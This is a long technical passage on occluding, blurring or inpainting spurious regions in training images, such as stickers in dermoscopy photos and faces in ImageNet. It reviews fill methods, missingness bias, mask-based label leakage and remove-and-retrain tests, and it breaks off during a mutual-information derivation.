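# Artifacts from occluding, blurring or inpainting spurious image regions during training

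## Why and how a known shortcut is covered up in training images

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a label to a picture. A training procedure adjusts the network's weights using thousands of labelled examples until its outputs match the labels. Training reinforces any pattern that goes along with the label, whether or not it has anything to do with the object in the picture.

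A well-known example comes from skin cancer images. Many research groups train classifiers on the International Skin Imaging Collaboration's public archive of dermoscopy images, which are magnified photographs of the skin that doctors use to assess moles and other lesions. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) reports coloured stickers in 46% of the benign images taken from the archive and in none of the malignant ones. A network can therefore learn that a sticker means benign. This rule is always correct for those images, but it would misclassify melanomas as benign in a clinic that put the same stickers beside every mole.

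*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test images from the same source as the training images but fails on images from elsewhere. In its toy example, stars always appear in the top right or bottom left of the picture and moons in the other two corners, so a network can tell them apart by position and ignore shape. The paper calls the cue behind such a rule a shortcut feature. For image editing, it is simpler to call the cue itself the shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where people will use the model. A confounder region is the part of an image that holds a known shortcut, such as a sticker, ruler or caption.

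Ordinary testing does not expose the problem, because the test images usually come from the same archive and contain the same stickers. Discarding every image with a sticker would remove the cue, but Nauta and colleagues would have lost 8,973 benign images that way. Covering the sticker keeps the rest of the photograph, though someone must already know about the shortcut and be able to locate it in each image.

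### The edit, pixel by pixel

A covered image x' comes from the original image x by

x' = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ fill

The mask m is the same size as the image, with a 1 at every pixel to replace and a 0 everywhere else. The fill is whatever goes into the masked pixels, and ⊙ means multiplication position by position. *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, 2021) uses this convention. Some other papers use a 1 for the pixels they keep, so the convention is worth checking before comparing formulas.

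Take a row of six grey pixels on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white): 200, 190, 40, 50, 60, 170. The three dark values are a sticker on pale skin, so the mask is 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0. With a fill of middle grey (128), the second pixel becomes 1 × 190 + 0 × 128 = 190, as before, and the third becomes 0 × 40 + 1 × 128 = 128. Other fills change the same three pixels in other ways:

| Fill | Row after the edit |
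|---|---|
| Constant grey | 200, 190, **128, 128, 128**, 170 |
| Faint noise around the average of the skin pixels (one possible draw) | 200, 190, **187, 185, 188**, 170 |
| Shuffled sticker pixels | 200, 190, **60, 40, 50**, 170 |
| Blur (average over three neighbouring pixels) | 200, 190, **93, 50, 93**, 170 |
| Linear interpolation from the edges | 200, 190, **185, 180, 175**, 170 |

Shuffling leaves the sticker as dark as before. The narrow blur softens its edges but does not change its middle pixel. A fill can therefore satisfy the formula and still leave the shortcut visible.

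The mask matters just as much. If the shortcut has a distinctive colour, a simple threshold may find it. *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images* (Mikolaj, Lin and colleagues, 2023) selects the yellow pixels of text and measuring marks on grey scans. If the shortcut is the whole background, the mask is everything outside the object. Newer pipelines use a general segmentation model for the outlining. *Corner Cases* (2025), for instance, uses Segment Anything.

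Most pipelines then dilate the mask, widening it by a few pixels on every side. Nauta and colleagues explain that their masks sometimes missed the rim of a sticker, and a program that fills a hole by continuing its surroundings might redraw the sticker from that rim. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) lists five kinds of mask error for robustness tests: a mask may be too small, too large or shifted, may have gaps, or may include regions that contain no shortcut.

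### What goes into the masked pixels

When a region is removed from a training image, other pixels have to fill it. This is because a convolutional network, the standard image classifier in most of the work on this subject, slides small filters across a complete rectangle of pixels and cannot skip a missing region. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) lists the usual substitutes and points out that nobody has a clear justification for treating any of them as "nothing".

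The simplest substitute is a single colour. Mikolaj and colleagues draw a black rectangle around each connected piece of the mask. Other groups use middle grey or the average colour of the training set. Black is appealing because its pixel values are zero, and a zero input ought to have little effect on a network. But many pipelines first rescale pixel values to run from −1 to 1, which makes grey zero instead. Jain and colleagues add that black is an arbitrary choice anyway once the mask covers only part of the image.

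Noise replaces each masked pixel with a random value. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg start with coarse random blotches and add a fine grain on top. Mikolaj and colleagues fit the noise to its surroundings. They take a box slightly larger than the marking, compute the mean and standard deviation of its unmarked pixels, and draw new values from a normal distribution with that mean and a tenth of that standard deviation. The small spread makes the repair less visible.

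Shuffling randomly rearranges the masked pixels, which destroys shapes but keeps colours, so a blue sticker becomes blue speckle. Tiling, a related method, copies a rectangle of background and repeats it across the masked region.

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, giving the nearest pixels the most weight. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) use a bell-shaped weighting with a standard deviation of up to 10 pixels. Because the average includes the masked pixels, a large sticker remains visible as a coloured smudge.

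Interpolation avoids this by working only from pixels outside the mask. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) set each missing pixel to a weighted mean of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, their equations depend on one another, so the computer solves them together. Rong and colleagues then add a little random noise, since a network might otherwise learn to recognise pixels that are exact averages.

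Inpainting predicts the content of a hole in a picture from the rest of the picture. Classical methods need no training. The fast marching method, available in the free OpenCV library, works inwards from the border of the hole, estimating each pixel from known pixels nearby. It works better on thin text than on large holes, which it fills without texture.

A trained inpainting network can fill a hole with texture learned from its training images. During training, parts of intact pictures are hidden, and the network's guesses are corrected against the hidden original. Nauta and colleagues took a network that already filled holes in celebrity portraits and trained it further on skin images without stickers, hiding random ellipses near the edge of the picture, where stickers tend to be. Images with stickers had to be left out, because the network might otherwise have learned to paint new ones.

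Some networks redraw the whole image, not just the hole. Two of the methods that Mikolaj and colleagues compare take a scan with text and output one without it, so pixels far from any text can change and the edit formula no longer holds exactly. The same is true of most current inpainting with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. According to *DinoLizer* (2025), an encoder compresses the entire image into a compact code, the model fills the hole within that code, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels, including those outside the mask.

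There is no agreed best way to fill the covered region. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls inpainting and blurring good candidates, but warns that the choice of inpainter or blur can cause its own problems.

### Origins, and the main alternative

Researchers filled in parts of images to explain classifiers before they did so to repair them. They slid a grey box across a picture and recorded where the classifier's confidence dropped. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018), Chang, Creager and colleagues objected that grey, blurred and noisy fills look nothing like natural photographs, so they used a generative network to supply plausible content.

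Explanatory interactive learning moved from explaining models to correcting them, by having a person correct a model's reasons as well as its answers. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019) introduced a method based on this idea, called CAIPI. The model picks an example, predicts its label and shows which parts of the input led to the prediction. If the label is correct but the reasons are not, the user marks the irrelevant parts. CAIPI then makes several copies of the example, called counterexamples, which keep the label but differ in the marked parts, and retrains the model with these copies included.

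A linear classifier shows why covering up a shortcut should reduce a model's reliance on it. Suppose the classifier's score is w₁ times a relevant feature plus w₂ times an irrelevant one. If two copies of an image differ only in the irrelevant feature, by a nonzero amount d, and must receive the same score, then w₂ × d = 0, so w₂ must be zero. The constraint on real networks is looser, but it still pushes them to rely less on the irrelevant feature.

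The preprint, *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), applies the method to small pictures of clothing. Each picture has a patch in one corner whose shade reveals the label during training, and the counterexamples randomise the patch. Because the originals stay in the training set, CAIPI only dilutes the shortcut, whereas covering the patch would remove it. With three counterexamples per original, one picture in four still has the shade that reveals the label. Teso and Kersting also allow the marked part to be replaced with content from another example of the same class. This would not help if the whole class shared the shortcut, since the replacement patch would reveal the label too. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) later applied interactive correction to images of plants.

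The main alternative leaves the pictures alone. An explanation penalty is an extra term in the training objective that punishes the model for relying on marked pixels. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, minimise

L = classification error + λ₁ Σ (A ⊙ ∂/∂x Σₖ log ŷₖ)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

where A is a mask with a 1 at each irrelevant pixel, ŷₖ is the probability that the model gives to class k, and θ stands for the model's weights. The first sum runs over all pixels of all training images. The derivative ∂/∂x measures how much the model's outputs would shift if a pixel changed slightly, so the middle term grows whenever the model is sensitive to a marked pixel. The last term is a standard brake on large weights. The number λ₁ sets the strength of the penalty, and Ross and colleagues recommend a value that makes the penalty about as large as the classification error.

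They prefer a soft penalty to removal because human markings may be imprecise and because a penalty doesn't require choosing a fill. However, the method needs a model with computable derivatives, while covering works with any classifier. The derivative also describes only the effect of small changes. A model may barely respond to a slightly paler sticker but still respond strongly when the sticker disappears. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) continues the work on such penalties and includes skin images with stickers among its tests.

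### How covering can fail

A filled image may look unlike any real one. It is then out-of-distribution, meaning so different from the training data that the model's output is unreliable. Jain and colleagues call the resulting shift in predictions missingness bias. The shift comes from the fill itself, not from the loss of the content it covers.

The fill may also become a shortcut itself. If only benign images had stickers, then only benign images have grey ellipses after the edit, and a model can use the ellipses to predict the label as well as it could use the stickers. Rong and colleagues call this class information leakage, meaning that the presence, position or shape of the mask reveals the label regardless of the fill colour.

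Finally, the fill may hide evidence that the classifier should use. A sticker can overlap the edge of a mole, and in the ultrasound scans of Mikolaj and colleagues the text often lies directly on the anatomy. Dilating the mask hides more of this evidence, but without dilation bits of the shortcut may remain. An inpainting network can also do less obvious harm by painting healthy-looking skin where there was none.

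### Finished models and retrained models

Much of the research on fills uses trained classifiers whose weights stay fixed. The experimenter covers part of an image and compares the classifier's output before and after. If the output changes, the classifier may have relied on the covered part, or the fill itself may have disrupted the prediction. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that this test cannot separate the two causes. In their view, a fill is uninformative only to a model that has learned to treat it that way. They therefore put the same fill into training and test images and train a new model from scratch. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the same case for retraining, which requires a full training run for every comparison.

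Retraining makes the fill familiar to the model, but it also lets the model learn from it. A classifier trained on hundreds of images with grey ellipses can learn to associate them with the benign class, which a finished classifier that never saw one in training cannot have done. A fill applied to a finished model should therefore look natural, but during training it matters more that the fill is unrelated to the label. A bright pink square does not reveal the label if it appears equally often, and in the same places, in both classes, whereas an inpainted patch too subtle for the human eye may reveal it if only benign images contain one.

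A clinic that trains a classifier on covered images must also decide whether to cover stickers in the images it later diagnoses. If it leaves them visible, the classifier's response is unpredictable because its training images contained no visible stickers. If it covers them, it needs software to find the sticker in every new photograph, and any error in the mask can directly affect the diagnosis.

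## Blacked-out and blurred regions in ImageNet photographs

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. Its most widely used version has about 1.4 million pictures in 1,000 categories, most of them animals and objects. Ordinary photographs rarely contain flat black squares, so these are usually new to a classifier trained on ImageNet when an experimenter adds them to a test image. ImageNet is therefore good for measuring the effect of a fill by itself, before considering spurious features such as stickers or rulers.

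### What black squares do to a trained classifier

Jain and colleagues tested two networks of similar size on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network with 26 million weights. ViT-S is a small vision transformer with 22 million weights, which cuts the picture into patches and relates them to one another instead of sliding filters across it. The researchers divided each photograph into a grid of 14 by 14 patches, each 16 pixels wide, and removed more and more of them. They blacked out the removed patches for the ResNet and left them out of the transformer's input. They removed patches in random order, most salient first or least salient first, judging salience by how much a patch affected a standard ResNet-50's output.

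They first measured how evenly the predictions were spread over the 1,000 categories, since the spread should be roughly even. They used the entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of images assigned to a category and the sum runs over all categories. It is highest when every category gets an equal share and zero when one category gets every image. With half the patches blacked out at random, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few categories, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, and the entropy fell steeply. The transformer's predictions stayed evenly spread. The ResNet's mistakes make some sense, since a photograph with black squares scattered over a grid resembles a crossword. For one picture of a flatworm, it predicted a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black, while the transformer predicted a flatworm or a sea slug.

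The ResNet also changed its prediction quickly when the least salient patches, usually background, were blacked out first. Lost content is a poor explanation for this, so the fill probably caused most of the change. To test whether the network still used the visible pixels, Jain and colleagues measured how closely its new predictions were related to its old ones in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. Once a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet's new predictions were largely unrelated to the picture, while the transformer's stayed close to its old ones.

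The same bias appeared in three other convolutional designs, and when the masks were irregular patches that followed the colours in the picture instead of black squares on a grid. Larger squares did less harm. Jain and colleagues also removed people from 21,634 photographs in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with outlined objects, and checked which other objects the networks detected. Blacking out the people changed the ResNet's list of objects more than dropping them from the transformer's input changed the transformer's list. Of their tests, this one most resembles covering a known shortcut, because the mask follows the outline of a real object and leaves visible the objects the classifier should find.

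The bias also makes it harder to find shortcuts. LIME, a popular explanation tool, covers random combinations of patches and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs to score each patch. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight different fill colours. For the ResNet, the top-scoring patches under one colour agreed with those under another barely more than random lists would. LIME could therefore give different answers about whether a classifier relies on a sticker, depending on the fill colour.

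### Other colours, blur and generated content

Jain and colleagues got much the same results as with black when they filled the removed patches with the dataset's average colour, one random colour per image, or a random colour for every pixel. Blurring the patches instead, with a standard deviation of 10 pixels, reduced the bias but did not remove it. Part of this improvement may come from content that the blur left in place, since the experimenters could still roughly recognise the subject of fully blurred photographs.

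In an appendix to their 2018 work on explanations, Chang and colleagues compared six ways to fill in removed parts of an image. Three ignore the surroundings of the removed area: the average colour of the training set, a blur and random colour. The other three use the visible pixels. One averages those in a 15-by-15-pixel window, and two are trained networks, a variational autoencoder and a generative adversarial network called Contextual Attention. The researchers hid random pixels in 1,000 ImageNet photographs, filled them in with each method and recorded the probability that a ResNet gave to the correct category. Random removal should leave the object recognisable, so a good fill should keep this probability high. Both trained networks did consistently better than the rest, and the three fills that ignore the surroundings did much worse.

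However, a high probability does not show that a fill is neutral, because a generative network may repaint what the mask was supposed to hide. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) that the most likely completion of a masked dog's snout is another snout. That would raise the score in this comparison while defeating the purpose of the edit. The comparison also covers only a classifier that has already been trained; Chang, Adam and Goldenberg did not compare fills during training until 2021.

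### How convolution spreads the edge of a fill

A convolutional filter computes a weighted sum over a small window, and many filters in the first layers respond to sudden changes in brightness. The simplest of these subtracts the pixel on the left from the pixel on the right. Applied to the row of six pixels used earlier (200, 190, 40, 50, 60, 170, where the three dark values are a sticker), it gives these outputs at the four inner positions:

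| Row | Filter output |
|---|---|
| Sticker left visible | −160, −140, 20, 120 |
| Black fill | −200, −190, 0, 170 |
| Middle grey fill | −72, −62, 0, 42 |
| Linear interpolation | −15, −10, −10, −10 |

A black fill removes the sticker but leaves stronger edges than the sticker had. A grey fill leaves weaker edges than black on this pale skin, but it would do worse on a dark background.

The first of the four positions is a visible skin pixel, but its output depends on the fill because the window overlaps the hole. The next layer takes these outputs as its input, so the fill's effect spreads one position further. After ten such layers, the fill affects positions up to ten pixels from the hole on every side. Real networks also shrink the picture between layers, which makes the effect spread much faster. By the last layers, few positions, if any, depend on visible pixels alone.

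A vision transformer can avoid this. It turns each patch of 16 by 16 pixels into a token, a list of numbers that includes a code for the patch's position. Later layers can process any number of tokens, so a patch can be dropped by deleting its token before the first of those layers. This leaves no fill and no edge, and the remaining tokens keep their position codes. Jain and colleagues drop every patch that the mask touches, which also removes some pixels outside the mask. In principle, a transformer could still infer the mask's shape and location from the missing position codes.

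Dropping tokens explains only part of the transformer's advantage. ViT-S still did much better than the ResNet when Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for both, though not as well as when they removed the tokens. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) still illustrates the difference between the two types of network with partly covered photographs that transformers classify correctly once the masked tokens are removed and that a ResNet-50 puts in plausible but wrong categories.

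### Layer masking

Balasubramanian and Feizi looked for a method like token dropping for convolutional networks. Their method, layer masking, passes the mask through each convolutional layer along with the image. They write 1 for a visible pixel and 0 for a hidden one, the reverse of the convention used so far.

1. Multiply the input by the mask, so that every hidden position becomes zero.
2. Give each hidden position that borders on a visible one the average of its visible neighbours. Treat the new values as visible and repeat, until the padding is as wide as the layer's filter. The method's name for this is neighbour padding.
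3. Apply the layer's filters to the padded input as usual.
4. Compute a new mask for the output, in which a position counts as visible if at least one visible position lay within its window.
5. Pass the output and the new mask to the next layer, where the first step wipes out whatever the padding produced deep inside the hole.

Near the end, most convolutional networks average each feature over the whole image. Layer masking divides this average by the fraction of the image that is visible, so masking a large region does not by itself weaken every feature. The remaining layers run as normal, and no retraining is needed.

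In the row of six pixels, the first round of padding gives 200, 190, 190, 0, 170, 170, and the second replaces the remaining zero with 180. The difference filter then returns −10, −10, −20 and −10, with no sharp edge. Step 4 has to keep outputs whose windows lie partly in the hole, because discarding them would shrink the visible region at every layer until nothing was left.

Balasubramanian and Feizi covered a growing share of each image in random 16-pixel patches and averaged a ResNet-50's accuracy over the whole range, from no covering to full covering. The average was 18% with black patches, 24% with grey and 58% with layer masking. Most of the gain comes from the padding that layer masking adds in the hole. Across several kinds of patch and orders of removal, grey averaged 44%, layer masking with plain zeros instead of padding 45%, and layer masking with padding 56%.

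With black or grey squares, accuracy fell faster when patches were removed at random than when the most salient ones were removed first, even though removing salient patches hides more of the object. This supports the crossword explanation, because salient patches tend to lie next to each other and merge into one blot, whereas random ones form a puzzle-like pattern.

### When the outline gives the object away

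A mask that closely follows an object's outline keeps the object's shape, so a black patch over the sunglasses on a face still looks much like sunglasses. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested how much predictions depend on such outlines. They covered the labelled object with a mask of exactly its shape and measured accuracy. They then cut the mask into quarters, moved each quarter to the opposite corner and measured accuracy again. This kept the mask's area and colour but broke up its outline.

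Breaking the mask also uncovers parts of the object, so accuracy should rise even if the outline has no effect. The size of the rise is therefore mainly useful for comparing fills, which all hide the same pixels. A smaller rise suggests that the intact outline was already helping the classifier. Layer masking had the lowest average accuracy with intact masks and the highest with broken ones, so its predictions depended least on the outline. With black or grey fills, the outline helped most for categories such as sunglasses and obelisk, which have distinctive shapes and are often about the same colour as the fill.

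The mask's colour can also mislead. Under a black mask, the ResNet often classified the prairie grouse, a brown bird, as a black grouse. An experimenter could conclude that the classifier relies on the bird's plumage and ignores its surroundings, when the mask had in effect replaced the brown plumage with black.

When a mask is used to cover a shortcut, the mask's outline matters more than its colour, because the user can choose any colour but must place the mask over the shortcut. The outline can therefore leak information about the class, and Rong and colleagues analyse this leakage with information theory.

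### The classifier's training decides how much a fill disturbs it

If black squares are harmful because they are unfamiliar, training on them should help. Jain and colleagues retrained both networks with half of the patches removed at random from the training images, and the ResNet then kept its original prediction far more often as patches disappeared. The transformer, which had dropped tokens from the start, hardly changed.

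Many ready-made classifiers have incidentally been trained on images with grey areas, because standard data augmentation, which alters training images at random to make a classifier more robust, often pastes them in. For a ResNet-50 trained in this way, Balasubramanian and Feizi found that masking random patches with plain grey gave an average accuracy of 72%, against 61% for their own method. Grey also gave better results with EfficientNet and MobileNet, two other convolutional networks trained on grey areas. They call augmentation only a partial solution, because it makes the grey colour harmless but the retrained ResNet still followed the mask's outline for categories such as sunglasses and megalith.

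Marcu and Prügel-Bennett (2022) showed in *On the Effects of Artificial Data Modification* that the kind of training matters too. They trained networks on the small images of CIFAR-10, a ten-category dataset, in four ways: with ordinary images, with MixUp (a blend of two images), with CutMix (a rectangle from one image pasted into another) and with FMix (the same with irregular shapes). They then distorted the test images and recorded which wrong categories the networks predicted more often. If the extra errors fall on the same category in run after run, the distortion has introduced something the network associates with that category. Their data interference index rises with the size of the increase in errors and with the share of the extra errors that fall on the most common category.

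| Distortion of the test images | Ordinary | MixUp | FMix | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black rectangle | 1.25 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 2.20 |
| Shuffled tiles | 2.82 | 2.40 | 0.59 | 0.31 |

Of these networks, CutMix is the least robust to black rectangles and the most robust to shuffled tiles, so their robustness ranking depends on the edit. When the test images had shuffled tiles, most of the ordinary networks' extra errors were misclassifications as "truck", probably because trucks have long straight edges. After Marcu and Prügel-Bennett removed that category and retrained the networks, they tended to misclassify images with a rectangle over them as "boat".

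Like Hooker and colleagues, they conclude that accuracy on covered images cannot separate lost evidence from a misleading fill: a rectangle over a cat's ears may hide what one classifier needs and suggest a truck to another. Their alternative compares the gap between training and test accuracy on covered images with the same gap on intact ones:

(training accuracy − test accuracy, covered) / (training accuracy − test accuracy, intact)

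The idea is that a robust network still recognises its training images when a small part of them is hidden, so the gap stays wide, while in a less robust network the gap closes sooner as more is covered. Swapping black patches for patterned ones changed the ratio little but changed plain accuracy noticeably. Calculating the ratio requires the original training images, which users of a ready-made classifier often lack.

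More recent work tries to correct the bias after training. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reports that a linear adjustment of the classifier's raw scores is enough to reduce the bias, so it calls the bias superficial. The paper adds that nobody yet knows how the bias varies with network type and image variety. Medical collections such as chest X-rays, where most pictures look alike, might behave differently from ImageNet.

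A simpler precaution is to apply the same fill elsewhere in the image as a control. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) masks an eighth of each image, choosing either the regions where a shortcut contributes most to the prediction, the regions where the real task evidence contributes most, or random regions. Masking the task regions lowered accuracy more than random masking in every combination of network and dataset except a ResNet on skin images, while masking the shortcut regions often left accuracy unchanged or improved it. If the fill alone were responsible, all three masks would have lowered accuracy about equally.

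Commercial systems that answer questions about pictures seem to handle blurred or masked regions fairly well, by a rough measure. In *Assessing Privacy Preservation and Utility in Online Vision-Language Models* (2026), answers about images with private details blurred were on average 75% similar to answers about the originals, compared with 74% when those details were masked. Similar wording is only weak evidence that an answer was still correct.

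### Blurred faces in ImageNet training

The largest experiments on training with blacked-out or blurred image regions come from privacy research, which makes the same edits to hide people rather than spurious features. For *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) marked 562,626 faces using a face detector and paid annotators. The faces appear in 17% of the photographs, although only three of the 1,000 categories are people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player).

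They made one copy of the dataset with the faces covered in the average grey of the training images, and another with the faces blurred. For the blur, they widened each face's box by a tenth of its diagonal on every side and blurred both the picture and the mask. The blurred mask fades gradually from 1 to 0, so the edited image has no sharp border for a filter to detect. They then trained 15 convolutional networks three times on each version and tested each network on images edited in the same way as its training images.

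Average accuracy fell from 70.0% to 69.4% with blur and to 69.1% with grey. ImageNet's official measure, top-5 accuracy, counts a prediction as correct if the right category is among the network's five best guesses. Top-5 accuracy fell from 89.1% to 88.6% with blur and to 88.4% with grey.

Losses were larger than average in a few categories. Top-5 accuracy under blur fell by 8.9 percentage points for harmonicas, 8.7 for masks and 6.0 for snorkels. Faces cover between a quarter and a third of the area of these objects, so the blur removes part of the object. Across all categories, the loss grew with the blurred share of the image, from 0.3 points where blur covered under 1% to 4.0 points where it covered at least 8%.

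In networks trained on images with blurred faces, accuracy fell by 12.8 points for Eskimo dogs and rose by 16.9 for Siberian huskies, although most photographs of either breed show no human face. These changes are probably not a cause for concern. The two breeds look so alike that the choice between them is close to arbitrary, and these networks tended to choose the husky. Top-5 accuracy changed by less than half a point for both. Anyone who compares accuracy by category before and after covering a shortcut could easily mistake such a swap for damage caused by the fill.

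Yang and colleagues also took networks trained on blurred faces and tested them on intact ones. Top-5 accuracy fell by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.4 when both sets were blurred. Faces are far more common in some categories than in others, appearing in 97.5% of bridegroom photographs but 0.1% of those of the rock beauty, a fish. A network could therefore use a blurred oval to identify a bridegroom, just as it could use a face. This shortcut would improve accuracy on blurred test photographs, so testing on intact ones is better at revealing it. The small additional loss on intact photographs suggests that relying on the blur did little harm overall, though the average could hide greater harm in categories where people are common.

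Networks pretrained on the edited images and then fine-tuned on other tasks did about as well as networks pretrained on the originals. This held for recognising small objects and scenes, and for detecting objects, including people. When the task was to recognise facial attributes, such as a smile or glasses, some networks did better after pretraining on edited images and others did worse.

A later study, *Privacy Blur* (2025), found similar results at larger scale. It trained an ImageNet classifier on images in which each face was replaced by a black square or a flat patch of the face's average colour. It also trained MetaCLIP, a model that links pictures to text, from scratch on its 2.1 billion training examples with faces covered in the same ways. The paper describes the loss in performance as slight and negligible.

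### When the covered object is the one to find

The outcome differs greatly when the fill always covers the object the model must recognise. In *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023) edited people's faces or whole bodies in COCO and in two datasets of street scenes filmed from cars, Cityscapes and BDD100K. They blurred these regions, filled them with flat grey, or replaced them using DeepPrivacy2, which inpaints people without receiving the hidden pixels. They trained models on the edited images and tested them on the originals.

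The scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model finds more of the targets with fewer false alarms. The targets are the outline of each person in the street scenes and the positions of body points, such as the eyes, elbows and knees, in COCO.

| Edited region | Test | Original | Blur | Grey | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Cityscapes | 35.0 | 34.9 | 34.9 | 35.0 |
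| Faces | BDD100K | 32.0 | 31.7 | 31.4 | 31.6 |
| Faces | COCO | 65.2 | 53.5 | 52.0 | 60.6 |
| Bodies | Cityscapes | 35.0 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 20.3 |
| Bodies | BDD100K | 32.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 12.8 |
| Bodies | COCO | 65.2 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 15.6 |

Faces made no difference in the street scenes because they are rare and tiny there. The detector found a face for only a quarter of the people in Cityscapes, but for nearly two thirds of those in COCO.

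With grey, the model's score on COCO for drawing a box around a whole person also fell, from 55.7 to 49.9. This suggests that the loss does not come only from the missing eyes and noses, which are among the points the model has to find. Hukkelås and Lindseth think the model had probably learned to associate blurred or grey areas with human bodies, a cue that is absent from unedited test images. The results for whole bodies fit this explanation, since a detector trained on people shown only as grey silhouettes scores almost nothing on people in ordinary clothes. But missing content would cause the same collapse, so measuring how much the model relied on the fill would require a further test on edited images.

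Grey ellipses beside benign moles would mark the images as benign in the same way, but the mole stays visible, so the classifier can also learn from it.

Replacing people with generated ones did far less harm than greying them out or blurring them, but scores still fell a great deal. Hukkelås and Lindseth blame bodies whose lighting did not match the scene, errors in the estimated pose, and very small figures, which the generator handled badly. Adjusting the colours to the surroundings raised the Cityscapes score from 20.3 to 21.5, and leaving the smallest figures unedited raised the BDD100K score from 12.8 to 19.9. Better generators appear to close more of the gap. In *Context-Aware Full Body Anonymization using Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), a detector trained on people painted by a diffusion model matched one trained on the original images, while training on people generated by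 DeepPrivacy2 again lowered precision.

The damage was mostly confined to the masked regions. When Hukkelås and Lindseth retrained a model on Cityscapes but left out the task of detecting people, editing the bodies did not affect detection of cars, buses, trucks, trains or motorcycles. It lowered the scores for bicycles and their riders, which overlap with people in the pictures.

All of these networks were convolutional, and the advantage of transformers may not carry over to training on filled images. *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval* (2026) reviews an earlier training study in which convolutional networks handled anonymised images better than vision transformers of similar size. This is consistent with the results of Jain and colleagues, whose transformer did best when it received no fill. In an anonymised training set, the fill is part of the picture, so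 a transformer turns it into tokens like the rest of the image.

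## Tests that delete pixels and retrain, where the mask reveals the class

The face-blurring experiments blurred faces whatever the photograph's category. Mask and label are linked much more closely in tests of explanation methods, because the classifier's own prediction helps decide which pixels are deleted. Researchers worked out the mathematics of class information leakage for these tests, and it applies equally well to covering a sticker with a grey oval.

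### Remove and retrain

An explanation method, also called an attribution method, scores every pixel for how much it contributed to a classifier's prediction. Different methods often give different scores for the same picture. Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed a test called ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain:

1. Train a classifier, then use the explanation method to score the pixels of every training and test image.
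2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the edited training images and measure its accuracy on the edited test images.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

If the method finds the pixels that matter, accuracy should fall steeply. As a control, Hooker and colleagues also removed pixels at random.

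The control removed 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs at random. A network trained on intact photographs classified 0.5% of the resulting images correctly, while networks retrained on such images reached 63.5%, compared with 76.7% on intact photographs. Most of the drop without retraining therefore came from the unfamiliar fill. Three standard explanation methods did worse than chance after retraining, because removing their top-ranked pixels reduced accuracy less than removing random ones. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine scores from many noisy copies of an image, did far better than chance.

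When accuracy does not fall, Hooker and colleagues suggest that either the removed pixels did not matter or the remaining ones contain the same information. A third possibility is that the new classifier recognises the class from the pattern of grey pixels. Srinivas and Fleuret had already remarked in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) that retraining gives the model extra cues, such as the positions of the missing pixels.

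*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examines L2X, a method that trains two networks together, on handwritten digits. A selector receives the whole image and picks the important pixels, and a predictor classifies the digit from those pixels alone. Even when the selector could pick only one pixel per image, the pair reached 96% accuracy. One pixel's brightness cannot distinguish ten digits, so the selector encodes the digit in the pixel's position, for example by choosing one place for a three and another for a seven. Jethani and colleagues warn that a classifier retrained for ROAR can learn such codes too.

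### Splitting the information into three parts

Mutual information measures how much one thing tells you about another. It builds on entropy, the measure of spread used in the ImageNet tests above, here with logarithms to base 2, so that the unit is the bit. The outcome of a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information between a label C and some clue B is the average drop in uncertainty about C once B is known:

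I(C;B) = H(C) − H(C|B)

H(C) is the entropy of the label, and H(C|B) is the average entropy that remains once the clue B is known. The difference between them is the mutual information, which is zero if the clue and the label are independent. The conditional version, I(C;B|D), is the average further drop in entropy from learning B when D is already known. *A Review of Feature Selection Methods Based on Mutual Information* (Vergara and Estévez, 2015) gives the formal definitions.

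Rong and colleagues use mutual information as a stand-in for the accuracy that a retrained classifier can reach, although it only sets limits on that accuracy. For example, with two equally common classes and half a bit of information about the label, the best possible classifier's accuracy is between 75% and 89%.

Let M be the mask and x' the filled image. The information that the two together give about the class can be added up in either order:

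I(C;M) + I(C;x'|M) = I(C;x') + I(C;M|x')

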